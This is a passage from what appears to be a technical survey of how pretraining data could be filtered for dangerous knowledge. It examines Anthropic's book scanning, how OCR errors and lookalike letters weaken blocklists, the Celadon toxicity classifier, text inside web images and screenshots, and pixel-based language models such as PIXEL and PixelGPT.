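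### The books Anthropic bought and cut up

Commercial developers seldom describe how they get their books. One account comes from a lawsuit in which three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for copying their work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (23 June 2025), the company first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, some of them scans. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project to find another way of getting books.

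Anthropic then bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Contractors removed the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF containing an image of every page and machine-readable text. Anthropic also made its own catalogue of the books.

To prepare a training set, engineers looked through the books and the catalogue for language, subject and author, and picked the subsets they thought would work best. They copied the chosen books, removed headers, footers and page numbers, and converted the text to tokens. Two subsets of the printed books, each only a fraction of what Anthropic had scanned, went into the data for two different models. In the steps the court describes, the models learned from the machine-readable text, not from the page images.

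A filter for dangerous subjects would also fit in the cleaning step. The court found that Anthropic could delete a book or a whole category at that point if it saw a reason to. The case was about copyright, so the court did not need to ask whether anyone had done so for safety. A classifier like the ones Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic could run on this text as it would on a web page, though the text would still contain any errors left by the OCR.

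Filtering matters more for Anthropic's books than for Harvard's because Anthropic was buying recent ones. One of the works in the lawsuit is a popular account of cancer immunotherapy. Anthropic also kept its library copies in their original form and planned to "store everything forever". A filter that deletes a book from the training copy leaves its page images in the library, where they would be available to train a later model on images.

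The court ruled that it was fair use to train on the books and to scan the ones Anthropic had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated copies. Other American developers can therefore cite at least one ruling in favour of buying and scanning books.

### What misread letters do to a blocklist

If an OCR program misreads each character independently with a probability of 2 per cent, it has a 0.98^12, or 78 per cent, chance of reading a 12-letter term correctly. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flags a document only when it finds two matches. If a document contains two 12-letter terms, once each, the chance that both are read correctly is 0.98^24, or 62 per cent, so the filter would miss more than a third of such documents. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance rises to 94 per cent for one term and 89 per cent for both.

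| Characters wrong | One term intact | Both terms intact | Both found, three mentions of each | Both found, one wrong letter allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 89% | 79% | over 99% | 99% |
| 2% | 78% | 62% | 98% | 95% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 82% | 78% |

Langlais and colleagues give a sentence from an old book as an example of text with few errors. It has "cer" for "her", "irom" for "from", and a stray "tho". Two wrong letters in about 180 is roughly 1 per cent, which is between the two rates in the calculation. Their example from a 1793 newspaper is far worse, with spaces inside words and whole phrases beyond recognition.

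Real errors are not independent, because they cluster on faded pages and in unusual typefaces. Suppose nine pages in ten have an error rate of 0.5 per cent and the tenth has 15.5 per cent, so that the average is still 2 per cent. Two terms on the same page then both survive about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent when errors are spread evenly. But about half of the failures fall on the one bad page in ten, where both terms survive only about 2 per cent of the time. An average error rate can therefore underestimate how well a filter works on most pages and greatly overestimate how well it works on the worst ones.

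Repeated mentions help a great deal. If a document uses each of the two terms three times, the blocklist finds at least one correct copy of both in 98 per cent of cases, even at a 2 per cent error rate. A chapter about a dangerous subject will usually repeat its main terms far more often than that. The filter will mostly miss documents that mention the subject in passing, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that such scattered passages teach a model more than one might expect. Repetition helps less if a developer splits books into pages or paragraphs before filtering, since each piece then has fewer mentions. It doesn't help at all if the OCR program misreads the same pair of letters every time in a given typeface, because every copy of the term in the book will then be wrong.

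A developer could also accept matches with one wrong letter. At a 2 per cent error rate, this raises the chance of finding both terms from 62 to 95 per cent, but it slows the search and causes more false alarms on short terms.

Trained classifiers reduce the problem in another way, by judging a whole passage. One misspelled term among 300 correct words may hardly change the score. A model in training can also learn just as well from the rest of the paragraph, so a garbled term may hide a document from a blocklist without making it much less instructive. But a classifier can only help with documents it receives, and in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter, a scan with only one readable term never reaches the classifier. Chen and colleagues' small classifier doesn't have this weakness because it scanned all the data.

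### Common Corpus and its classifier

PleIAs assembled Common Corpus, a training set of just under 2 trillion tokens, all out of copyright or under open licences. Its largest part, at 886 billion tokens, is digitised books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. American newspapers alone supply 199 billion.

Langlais and colleagues built several tools for badly digitised text. Besides OCRoscope, they made OCRerrcr, a model that marks individual misread words, and OCRonos, which corrects them. OCRonos is a version of Llama 3 8B that PleIAs trained further on such text. In their example, it turns "Theguaran tees" back into "The guarantees" and "morta litytables" into "mortality tables". Only the spaces in those phrases were wrong, but a blocklist would still have missed them. OCRonos also replaces a wrong word, turning "through are insurance program" into "through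 the insurance program".

Correcting text before filtering it should therefore help a blocklist. But Langlais and colleagues say that OCRonos can act as a rewriting tool on badly damaged text, so it may invent a plausible passage to replace an unreadable one, as OCR models sometimes do.

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted to deal with the racism and violence in old books and newspapers. They tried an existing toxicity classifier on a sample and found that it generalised very poorly. The classifier, trained on modern web text, gave higher scores to text with many capital letters, which are common in old newspapers, and was too sensitive to words like "fear" and "army". They also cite Borenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate.

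So they trained their own, called Celadon, on samples of the kind of text it would have to judge. They took 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, corrected them with OCRonos, which left some errors, and had Llama 3.1 score each passage from 0 to 3 for five kinds of harm. People labelled only 15 passages, which the team used to refine Llama's prompt. Celadon is a small model with about 140 million parameters and a separate output for each kind of harm. The team trained it on 640,808 of the passages, leaving out most of the harmless ones so that the harmful and harmless groups were the same size.

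The team then tested it on about 133,000 passages held out from training. The paper's five results tables all have the same heading, so the labels below follow the order in which Arnett and colleagues list the categories.

| Kind of harm | Training passages scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
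| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

Plain accuracy overstates the classifier's performance. A program that always answered 0 for disability would score about 98 per cent. Weighted accuracy, which allows for the rarity of the higher scores, is between 70 and 75 per cent. Both columns measure agreement with Llama 3.1, not with people, and Llama tended to react to any description of violence. They also don't separate the effects of OCR errors and old-fashioned language, which would require running the classifier on the same passages with and without the errors.

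Celadon scored 100,000 passages in five minutes on one H100 chip, while Llama took nearly three and a half hours. Celadon therefore makes the first pass, and Llama handles the passages it flags. If a passage's total score is between 4 and 6, or one category scores 3 and the rest 0, Llama adds a content warning. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage to remove the harmful content while keeping its style. Other passages stay as they are.

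The policy is deliberately lenient because public-domain text is scarce and the team wanted to preserve its historical character. Each category can score at most 3, so a total of 7 requires points in at least three categories. A passage that is extremely violent but otherwise unobjectionable would get a warning and stay in the dataset. Few passages can have reached the rewriting stage, because every category except violence generally scored above 0 in less than 5 per cent of texts. When Celadon is wrong, it also tends to score too low.

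For dangerous knowledge, most of these choices would have to be reversed. A warning in front of a method for making a poison leaves the method in the training data, and a classifier that leans towards low scores would let too much through. Celadon also has no category for such knowledge. But Arnett and colleagues' approach to building it would still apply, with experts labelling scanned pages on the dangerous subject instead of Llama scoring pages for toxicity. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to recognize the subject in text damaged by OCR, which it could not learn from clean web pages or model-written examples.

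## Slides, screenshots and captioned web pictures

The books and PDFs described so far reached language models as text, after OCR or extraction. Web pictures usually reach a model as images, each with a little text from the surrounding page. A text filter can check only that surrounding text, so how useful it is depends on how many of the words in the picture also appear there.

### The text beside the picture

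A web page includes a picture by giving its address and, often, alt text, a short description for people who cannot see it. Builders of captioned collections use the alt text as the caption. This caption may not help a filter identify what the picture contains, just as "from my grandfather's notebook" did not show that the page was about beekeeping.

A presentation file stores the words on its slides as characters. If a website exports each slide as an image, the export loses those characters and the speaker's notes. A deck saved as a PDF often keeps a text layer that a PDF pipeline can extract. A screenshot has no text layer, so developers who train on screenshots add text from elsewhere, such as the page's HTML or a question with its answer.

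| What enters training | What a text filter can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Web picture with a caption | Alt text, file name, address | Words in the picture |
| Slide exported as an image | Title of the deck, and a transcript if the site has one | Words on the slide |
| Screenshot with its HTML | Text of the page | Words inside pictures on the page |
| Screenshot with a question | Question and answer | Everything else on the screen |

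The last row gives a filter the least information. The question "What is the value in the third row?" and the answer "4.2 grams", for example, do not reveal the subject. Such pairs are common in the later stages of training, when a model learns to answer questions about pictures. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on a more efficient training method, gives a breakdown of LLaVA-OneVision, an open dataset of this kind. Documents, charts and screens make up 20.6 per cent of it and general text recognition another 8.9 per cent. Together they are about a third of the part that has pictures.

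### LAION: a billion pictures with words in them

From 2021 to 2023 the main open collections of captioned images came from LAION, a German non-profit. LAION took pairs of image URLs and alt text from Common Crawl and scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, then dropped pairs that scored below about 0.28. The collections are now mostly of historical interest, though one recent open model still trained on 4.4 million LAION images.

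Lin, He and colleagues (2023) made the largest count of the writing in these pictures, in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They used a program that finds and reads text to search 1.99 billion pictures from LAION-2B, the English part of the collection. It found text in 1.08 billion of them, or 54.6 per cent. In 664 million, at least one word in the picture also appeared in the caption. The other 420 million, about a fifth of the collection, contain writing that shares no exact word with the caption.

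Even when a caption shares words with its picture, it may give a filter very little to check. Lin and colleagues calculated the share of caption words that also appear in the picture, which was 28 per cent for pictures with text, or 56 per cent if near-matches count. A filter's designer would want the reverse, the share of the picture's words that appear in the caption. A diagram with 200 words and a four-word caption taken from its title would score 100 per cent on Lin and colleagues' measure, but a filter could check only four of the 200 words.

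Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand in *T-MARS*. In 46.7 per cent, the picture had no writing and matched its caption. Another 9.8 per cent had unrelated writing, such as the name of a website. In 19.1 per cent, both the writing and the rest of the picture matched the caption, and in 20.7 per cent only the writing matched, as with many book covers. The remaining 3.7 per cent did not match at all. About half of the pictures contained writing, close to the 54.6 per cent from the machine count.

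Most of the text in these pictures is short, such as logos, advertisements and titles on covers. Pictures with whole paragraphs matter most for dangerous knowledge, and they are much rarer. Lin and colleagues mention that their program coped badly with pictures of more than 100 separate words, which they estimate make up about 2 per cent of the collection. That is still some 40 million pictures, and their count is least reliable for these.

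### Why matching captions teaches reading

CLIP has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. Each training step uses several thousand pictures with their captions. Training moves each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. If twenty of the pictures are book covers, recognising a book narrows the choice to twenty captions, and the easiest way to tell those apart is by the titles printed on the covers. The model therefore makes fewer mistakes once it can match printed words in pictures to the same words in captions, even though it isn't explicitly taught to read.

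Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, another model that learns from captioned pictures. They trained versions of it on different selections of 3 million LAION picture-caption pairs, then trained and tested each version on answering questions about pictures.

| Pictures in the 3 million pairs | Questions about writing in pictures (TextVQA) | Questions about ordinary photographs (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|
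| Random selection | 15.36% | 71.07% |
| No writing | 13.65% | 71.22% |
| Writing, but no word shared with the caption | 13.97% | 71.11% |
| Writing, with at least 30% of the caption's words in the picture | 19.28% | 67.40% |

Training on pictures that contain writing barely improved the model's reading when the captions shared no words with the writing in the pictures. When the captions did share words with it, the model's score rose by more than five points on reading questions and fell by nearly four on ordinary photographs. The reading scores are all low because 3 million pairs is a small training set.

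CLIP learns something closer to spotting words this way than to reading sentences. Lin and colleagues drew words and two-word phrases on blank backgrounds and measured how well CLIP matched each image to its text. Longer words scored better, but very long phrases scored worse, and they concluded that CLIP probably works word by word. A model like this might connect a slide headed "Propolis" with beekeeping but learn nothing from the instructions underneath.

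Filtering with CLIP also affected what LAION contained. When Lin and colleagues painted over all the writing in LAION pictures, the average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting over similar areas at random lowered it only to 0.326. With a cut-off of 0.28, a slide whose caption repeated its heading was more likely to be included than one with a vague caption. CC12M, a smaller collection filtered by fixed rules instead of CLIP, had writing in 37 per cent of its pictures.

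In MMC4, a dataset in which pictures alternate with the text of web pages, 50 per cent of the 527 million pictures contain text. Only 3 per cent of the words in the accompanying passages also appear in the picture, but the passages are much longer than captions, so a filter has a better chance of recognising the subject from them.

In 2023 several teams saw text in pictures as a nuisance, because they wanted models that recognise objects. Maini and colleagues' method, T-MARS, finds the text in a picture, covers it with the surrounding colour, scores the covered picture against its caption with CLIP, and drops the lowest-scoring half of the collection. On 64 million LAION pairs, this raised one model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, from 26.3 to 32.5 per cent. Finding text takes about a tenth of the computation needed to recognise the words. T-MARS would also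 remove many text-only slides, whatever their subject, but it would keep a slide with a large photograph that fits the caption.

Developers who want models to read documents now have the opposite aim, and they may not need captions to achieve it. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained vision encoders of up to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web pictures without captions. To test an encoder, they froze it, connected it to the language model Llama 3 8B, and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. The largest encoders roughly matched CLIP-style ones on questions about text and charts. Training on a higher share of pictures with writing helped most with those questions. The encoders learned to tell letter shapes apart without captions, and the language model then learned what the shapes meant from the question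 data. Deleting suspicious captions but keeping the pictures would therefore not stop a model from learning to read the writing in them.

Fan and colleagues also ran two filters on their pictures. One for any writing kept 50.3 per cent, and a stricter one for charts, tables and documents kept 1.3 per cent, or about 26 million pictures. Their encoders received each picture at 224 by 224 pixels, so a page of 50 lines would have fewer than five pixels per line, too few to make out the letters. At that size a model could learn from a slide's heading but hardly from a full page. Later models take larger images, so they may learn more from the same files.

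### Pix2Struct: screenshots as pretraining

Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Pix2Struct*, trained a model on a harder task than matching. The researchers, most of them at Google, used the addresses in C4, a large web text corpus, to revisit the pages and save 80 million screenshots with their HTML.

For each screenshot, a program reduced the page's HTML to its nested structure, the visible text, and the file names and alt text of pictures. It picked the largest piece that fitted a length limit of at most 1,024 characters, drew a box around the matching area of the screenshot, and covered half of the text in that area. The model received the altered screenshot and had to write out the whole piece of simplified HTML, including the covered words.

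For the visible words, this exercise is much like OCR, but the model has to predict the covered words from the rest of the page, just as a language model predicts missing text. On a page that lists programming languages, for example, it might have to fill in "Python". Pix2Struct is therefore an early example of a model trained to predict language from web pages it received as pixels.

Training on screenshots was unstable and slow until the researchers added 30,000 steps at the start in which the model only copied out snippets of books, which a program had drawn in random fonts and colours. For later training on question answering, they drew the question across the top of the picture, so the model received it as pixels too.

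The larger version, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 58.6 per cent on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, where the previous best was 45.5. It scored 76.6 on scanned documents, below the 84.7 of a system built specially for documents. All nine tests supply a picture, so they cannot show whether the model retained any facts from the 80 million pages.

A text filter could do well on data of this kind, because the page's HTML comes with the screenshot. It would have to check the whole page, since the text outside the box is also in the screenshot, and it would still miss words inside the page's pictures. A developer who had already filtered the C4 text would need to run the filter again on the newly visited pages, because some will have changed since C4's builders copied them.

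### What the newer collections contain

In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the Apertus 1.5 models, which come from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. They sorted pictures into 61 types, 26 for graphics and 35 for photographs, and used a version of CLIP to label about 1 per cent of each of six large collections. Those six supply more than half of the 822 million picture samples available for the smaller Apertus model.

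Three of the collections, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, BLIP3 and DataComp, consist of general web pictures. The other three are parts of MINT-1T, which interleaves text and images, and their pictures come from web pages, PDFs and scientific papers on arXiv. In most of the six, graphics and photographs are about equally common. Among the graphics, brand logos, book and magazine covers, scientific plots, technical imagery and text laid over pictures are over-represented, while data tables, maps and flowcharts are relatively scarce. Slides and screenshots are neither over-represented nor scarce. Diagrams and charts dominate the PDF part of MINT-1T, and the arXiv part is almost all graphics.

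Xu and colleagues plot each type's share without printing the percentages, but they give the standard deviation of the shares in each collection, which limits what the percentages can be. For the arXiv pictures, the shares of the five broad groups of graphics have a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Five shares that average 20 per cent can vary that much only if one of them is between 86 and 95 per cent, so diagrams and charts must make up about that much of the arXiv graphics. In the other five collections, the standard deviation for the 26 narrow types is about 3 to 4 points, so no single type, including slides and screenshots, can exceed about a quarter of the graphics, or roughly an eighth of all the pictures.

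Lin and colleagues found that CLIP's scores depend heavily on written words, so CLIP may mislabel a photograph with a prominent sign. Xu and colleagues checked the labels by looking at sample pictures, but chose ones that CLIP had labelled with high confidence.

They also replaced poor captions with descriptions written by other models. This could help a text filter if the new caption quotes the writing in the picture, but not if it only says "a slide with a diagram". The first stage of training used about 188 million MINT-1T pictures with no accompanying text.

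*MonkeyOCRv2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents what its team believes is the largest collection of document images for pretraining, with 113 million images in 17 languages. Only 8 million are whole pages, far fewer than in Pix2Struct's set. The other 105 million are pieces cut from pages, such as a paragraph, a table or a formula. About 46 per cent of the images are synthetic, made by programs that rendered text taken mostly from language-model training sets. The real ones come from FinePDFs and other document collections, and from newspapers, handwritten notes and presentation slides that the team gathered.

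Every image in the set has a transcript or similar label. For real pages, several OCR systems read each piece, and the team kept the version that agreed best with the others. A filter could therefore check the transcripts, though cutting up the pages makes a blocklist less effective, as it does with books. A developer who had removed a document from the FinePDFs text would also have to remove its page images from this set.

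The team uses the collection to train a small vision encoder that other developers can attach to their own language models. During pretraining, a separate text decoder writes out the transcripts, and the team then discards it. Much of what the system learned about the content of the pages is probably lost with the decoder, while the encoder keeps the ability to tell characters apart.

### How much of it is technical

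Nobody appears to have measured how much of the slide and screenshot material in training sets is technical or scientific. The nearest figures come from *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), a test of how well search systems find documents that help to answer a question with a picture attached. Its pictures cover 29 subjects. Screenshots make up 95.1 per cent of those from Ask Ubuntu, an operating system forum, and 86.2 per cent of those about Apple products. In quantum computing, 61.1 per cent are diagrams; in bioinformatics, 61.1 per cent are charts; and in biology, 68.1 per cent are photographs.

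These figures give the share of pictures on a technical subject that are screenshots, so they don't show how many screenshots are about technical subjects. They also describe a test set whose builders chose the subjects. Still, they suggest that people often use screenshots to ask about software, which could matter to a developer worried about hacking, and that life science specialists more often share charts and photographs.

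## PIXEL: learning language from rendered text alone

Pix2Struct received web pages as pixels but wrote its answers in characters, whereas PIXEL, from the same year, uses pixels for both input and output. In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) drew English text as images, hid parts of the images and trained a network to redraw the missing parts. They wanted a model for the thousands of written languages that existing models serve badly, and were not studying filtering. But if a network can learn English this way, it could in principle also learn from a scanned page with no transcript.

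### From text to patches and back

A rendering program draws each passage as a single line of text in an image 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide. Cutting the image every 16 pixels gives 529 square patches in reading order, and a black patch marks the end of the text. The network receives each patch as a list of pixel values. It has no vocabulary, the fixed list of word pieces that an ordinary language model matches its input to.

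The text was English Wikipedia (2 billion words) and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books (1.1 billion words). Rust and colleagues chose these to allow a fair comparison with BERT, Google's 2018 text model, which had trained on nearly the same material. Rendering the text produced 16.8 million strips, so on average a strip holds about 185 words and a word takes up nearly three patches.

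Training hides a quarter of the patches in each strip, in runs of one to six that average 3.1 patches, or roughly one word. The researchers hid runs because filling in single patches would mostly have meant finishing half-drawn letters, which takes little knowledge of English. An encoder with 86 million parameters processes the visible patches. A smaller decoder then fills the gaps with placeholders and predicts the pixels of each hidden patch. The training error is the squared difference between predicted and true pixel values, averaged over the hidden patches that contain text. Training took eight days on eight Nvidia A100 chips and went through the text about 16 times. The researchers then discarded the decoder and kept the encoder.

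Squared error favours a blend of the likely words when the visible text leaves the hidden word uncertain. Suppose a strip reads "She lifted the lid and looked at the" and the hidden next word is equally likely to be "bees" or "comb". Take a pixel that is black (1) in one word and white (0) in the other. Predicting 1 or 0 is wrong half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 0.5 always gives an error of 0.25. The best drawing is therefore an overlay of both words, grey where they differ, and PIXEL's attempts at long gaps come out as blurred text. The drawing is sharper when the visible text determines the hidden word. In one passage from outside the training data, the name "Barack Obama" near the beginning allowed the network to fill a later gap correctly.

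### PIXEL against BERT

To test an encoder like this, researchers attach a small output layer and train the whole network further on labelled examples of a task. Rust and colleagues did this for both models, in 32 languages and 14 scripts.

| Task | PIXEL | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| English, labelling parts of speech | 96.7 | 97.2 |
| English, sentence structure | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| English, average of the GLUE tests | 74.1 | 80.0 |
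| English, finding the answer in a passage | 81.4 | 88.2 |
| Coptic, labelling parts of speech | 96.0 | 26.5 |
| Korean, labelling parts of speech | 94.2 | 60.0 |
| Korean, finding the answer in a passage | 78.0 | 14.9 |
| Amharic, finding names | 47.7 | 0 |

GLUE is a set of nine English tests, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. PIXEL came close to BERT on word-level grammar but fell behind on most tests that depend on the meaning of whole sentences. The widest gap on GLUE was in judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, where PIXEL scored 38.4 and BERT 60.3. PIXEL was also worse than BERT at linking words far apart in a sentence. Its GLUE average of 74.1 is still well above what a network could get from letter shapes alone. A similar network that had learned from photographs averaged 58 after a later team gave it the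 same GLUE training.

The large wins in other scripts were due more to BERT's weaknesses than to PIXEL's strengths. BERT's vocabulary lacks most Coptic characters, so it replaced 94 per cent of the Coptic input with the same "unknown" marker. PIXEL had no Coptic in its training text either, but it received the characters' shapes and could learn from the labelled examples. BERT usually did better in languages written in Latin letters.

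PIXEL also handled misspelled text better than BERT. The researchers swapped letters for near-identical characters from other alphabets, in both the labelled training examples and the test. PIXEL's accuracy at tagging English parts of speech stayed above 92 per cent, while BERT's fell to 38. A blocklist would miss "propolis" spelled with a Cyrillic "о", just as it missed "propo1is". Once rendered, the word looks practically the same as the correct spelling, so a developer who trains on rendered text would need to convert lookalike letters before filtering.

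### Lining up letters with patches

PIXEL divides a strip of rendered text into patches without regard to where words begin or end. The word "the" might start at the left edge of a patch in one sentence and in the middle of a patch in the next, so the network receives different pixels for the same word. Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) found in *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* that the most common patches were slightly shifted copies of "the" and "he". The network had to learn separately that the shifted copies of each word meant the same thing.

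The best remedy tested was to start each word at a patch boundary and draw exactly two characters (a bigram) per patch, padding with white space. This makes the strips longer but gives every word one fixed appearance. With this rendering, a model of 22 million parameters averaged 75.4 on GLUE, slightly above the 74.1 of the original PIXEL, which has 86 million. The same small model scored 71.0 with the old rendering. At the original size, bigram rendering reached 78.0, closing about two thirds of the gap to BERT.

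The gain depends on control over the layout, but the typesetter and the scanner have already set the layout of a scanned page. Lotz and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the layout between pretraining and later training. A small model that pretrained on bigrams and then trained on the old rendering fell to 53.0 on GLUE, and the reverse switch gave 61.1.

PIXEL's accuracy also depends on the font. When Rust and colleagues trained it for the film-review test in three fonts, accuracy was 89.6 per cent in the original font, 84.2 in a similar font with serifs, and 72.9 in one that replaces each letter with a picture of an animal or object. The last figure is remarkably high, but the five-point drop from adding serifs suggests that real pages, with their many typefaces, stains and crooked lines, would be much harder. Borenstein and colleagues applied the method to scanned historical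 documents in 2023, but the other models in this section learned from clean images of text. Their developers already had that text as characters, so they could have run any text filter on it before rendering it.

### What the layers contain

Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pixology*, examined what PIXEL had learned at each of its encoder's 12 layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. They froze the network, averaged the patch vectors at each layer, and trained a small classifier on the averages to predict a property of the sentence, such as its length, the depth of its grammatical structure or the tense of its main verb. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information. They ran the same tests on BERT and on ViT-MAE, a network with PIXEL's design that had learned from photographs.

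PIXEL's lowest layers did about as well as ViT-MAE's, so they contain mostly surface features. Accuracy then rose, levelling off after layer 5 on probes for sentence length and peaking at layer 7 on probes for the presence of particular words. Accuracy on grammar probes peaked at layer 9, later than in BERT. In the higher layers, PIXEL overtook BERT on properties that often show in a word's ending, such as tense. It stayed far behind on probes that require understanding meaning, such as detecting an unsuitable replacement for a noun or verb. BERT receives whole words and word pieces as input, whereas PIXEL spends several layers recovering them from pixels. Tatariya and colleagues suggest that additional layers might help.

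The bigram model had beaten the original on GLUE, but its layers did worse on the probes. After both models had trained further on a task, the bigram model did better. Probes on a freshly pretrained network may therefore be a poor guide to what it can learn to do, and Tatariya and colleagues warn that a network does not necessarily use everything a probe can find in it.

### Predicting the next patch

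PIXEL cannot generate text, because its encoder turns a strip of rendered text into vectors and its decoder draws only pixels. *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PixelGPT, which works more like current language models, predicting each patch from the patches before it as they predict the next token. PixelGPT has 317 million parameters and was trained on rendered academic papers, Wikipedia and web pages.

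PixelGPT has nearly four times as many parameters as PIXEL, but its GLUE average, 74.2, was almost the same. After training on 10 billion patches it scored below 55, while comparable text models were already at about 70. It passed PIXEL only at around 200 billion patches, when it was less than five points behind the researchers' own text model and still improving. Its output is a row of pictures, so getting text from it requires an OCR program.

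Later models are larger and cover more languages. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) reports that pretraining on four languages in four scripts gave much better results than English alone on almost all languages outside the Latin script. For *MIXAR* (2026), Hu, Tai and colleagues trained models of up to 477 million parameters that write in eight languages. These models use larger patches, 32 pixels square. A second round of training that rewards legible output roughly doubled their accuracy at completing passages. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the largest MIXAR model got 13.4 per cent of the English items right, while a text model a quarter of its size, trained on the same corpus, got 18.8 per cent. The MIXAR model's accuracy fell sharply in fonts missing from its training data.

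The best GLUE scores for pixel models so far come from Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*. An 86-million-parameter model trained only on rendered English web text reached 78.7, and a 307-million-parameter model trained on 16 languages reached 79.6, about level with BERT. The researchers still found a gap on probes for complex meaning. They averaged the best three runs for each test, and the choice of runs greatly affects pixel models' scores.

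### How reliably such models learn tasks

In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained PIXEL and BERT on the same 24,000 labelled examples of an inference task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. They trained each model ten times, with different random starting points, at each of six learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the network. BERT learned the task in all 60 runs, while PIXEL learned it in 33. PIXEL failed every time at the lowest rate and at the highest, 0.00005, but succeeded in nine of ten runs at 0.00004.

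PIXEL also learns slowly. In a separate comparison with a longer time limit, three of ten PIXEL runs never got far above guessing. The other seven reached their best accuracy after a median of 21 passes through the data, while BERT needed 3. In one run, PIXEL stayed near chance for ten passes and then began to improve sharply. Someone who stopped that run during the first ten passes would have concluded that PIXEL could not learn the task.

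The researchers then varied the number of labelled examples but kept the number of training steps the same. The table gives the average accuracy of three runs.

| Task | Labelled examples | PIXEL | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (guessing gives about 50%) | 2,000 | 65.9% | 89.9% |
| | 8,000 | 77.9% | 91.9% |
| | 24,000 | 80.4% | 92.6% |
| Inference (guessing gives about 33%) | 8,000 | 59.4% | 73.4% |
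| | 24,000 | 65.6% | 77.2% |

Both models got nearly every training example right by the end of training, so PIXEL's weakness was in generalizing to new sentences. One bad run lowers its average when trained on 24,000 film reviews. In a follow-up with ten runs, eight scored between 85.7 and 88.0 per cent and two scored about 68. Even the best of the ten scored below BERT's worst run with 2,000 examples.

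Much of this seems to come from what the encoder learns in pretraining. When Tang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a simple classifier on top, PIXEL scored 66.7 per cent on film reviews and BERT 86.1. Training the whole network raised PIXEL by 19 points and BERT by 6. They also tried training the encoder on another task first, using two starting points from which PIXEL had repeatedly failed at the inference task. Successful runs rose from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10 after training on recognising paraphrases, and to 9 in 10 after training on sorting Bible verses by topic.

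Once PIXEL has learned a task, typos hardly affect it. With a typo rate of 40 per cent, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 85.5 to 82.6 per cent, while BERT's fell from 92.3 to 73.5. RoBERTa, a text model with more pretraining, still scored 86.1 on the same reviews, so a better text model can match or beat PIXEL even on text with many typos.

These experiments used the original PIXEL and models of similar size or smaller, not MIXAR or the 307-million-parameter model from Kesen and colleagues, which may be easier to train. But the direction of the results agrees with a 2022 observation by Rust and colleagues that PIXEL did far better on a Korean question set with 60,000 training examples than on one with 1,600.

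### Language skill and stored facts

PIXEL and its successors show that a network can learn a good deal of English from pixels alone, but they don't show how much a model of current size could learn this way. The largest of these pixel models has 477 million parameters, about a fourteenth as many as the models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments. If PixelGPT's patches hold as much text as PIXEL's, its 200 billion patches come to about 70 billion words, whereas the pretraining mix for Olmo 3 was nearly 6 trillion tokens.

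The tests also don't measure how much knowledge PIXEL retained from its training data, which is what a developer worried about dangerous knowledge would want to know. Most of them supply the information needed to answer. An inference question contains both sentences, and a question about a passage comes with the passage. As with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, a model could score well when given the passage and still have retained very little. The "Barack Obama" example has the same weakness, because the name was already in the strip.

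There is only indirect evidence on whether PIXEL learns facts. It was worse than BERT at picking out names in English news (89.5 against 92.9), and Rust and colleagues suspect that it might benefit from an addition that seems to help character-based models memorise names. But the training method does reward learning facts. If a strip reads "Propolis is a resin collected by" and the next word is hidden, the network lowers its error by drawing "bees", much as a text model does by predicting the token. It would be surprising if a much larger model trained this way retained no facts.

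A developer would also need to know whether a model can use facts learned from pixels to answer typed questions. Chai and colleagues ran a related experiment, but it measured GLUE scores rather than recall of facts. They trained one model on 40 billion text tokens and another on the same amount of text plus 40 billion patches of unrelated rendered text. On typed input, the text-only model scored 76.3 and the mixed one 75.4, so the additional patches did not help. A third model also trained on 9.6 billion tokens of paired data, in which each rendered passage was followed by the same passage as text. It scored 76.9. These differences are small and could be due to chance. But on rendered input, the paired training raised the score from 64.8 to 69.4, which suggests that transcripts help a model connect what it learns from the two forms of text.

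## Visual pretraining: learning science from page images without extracting the text

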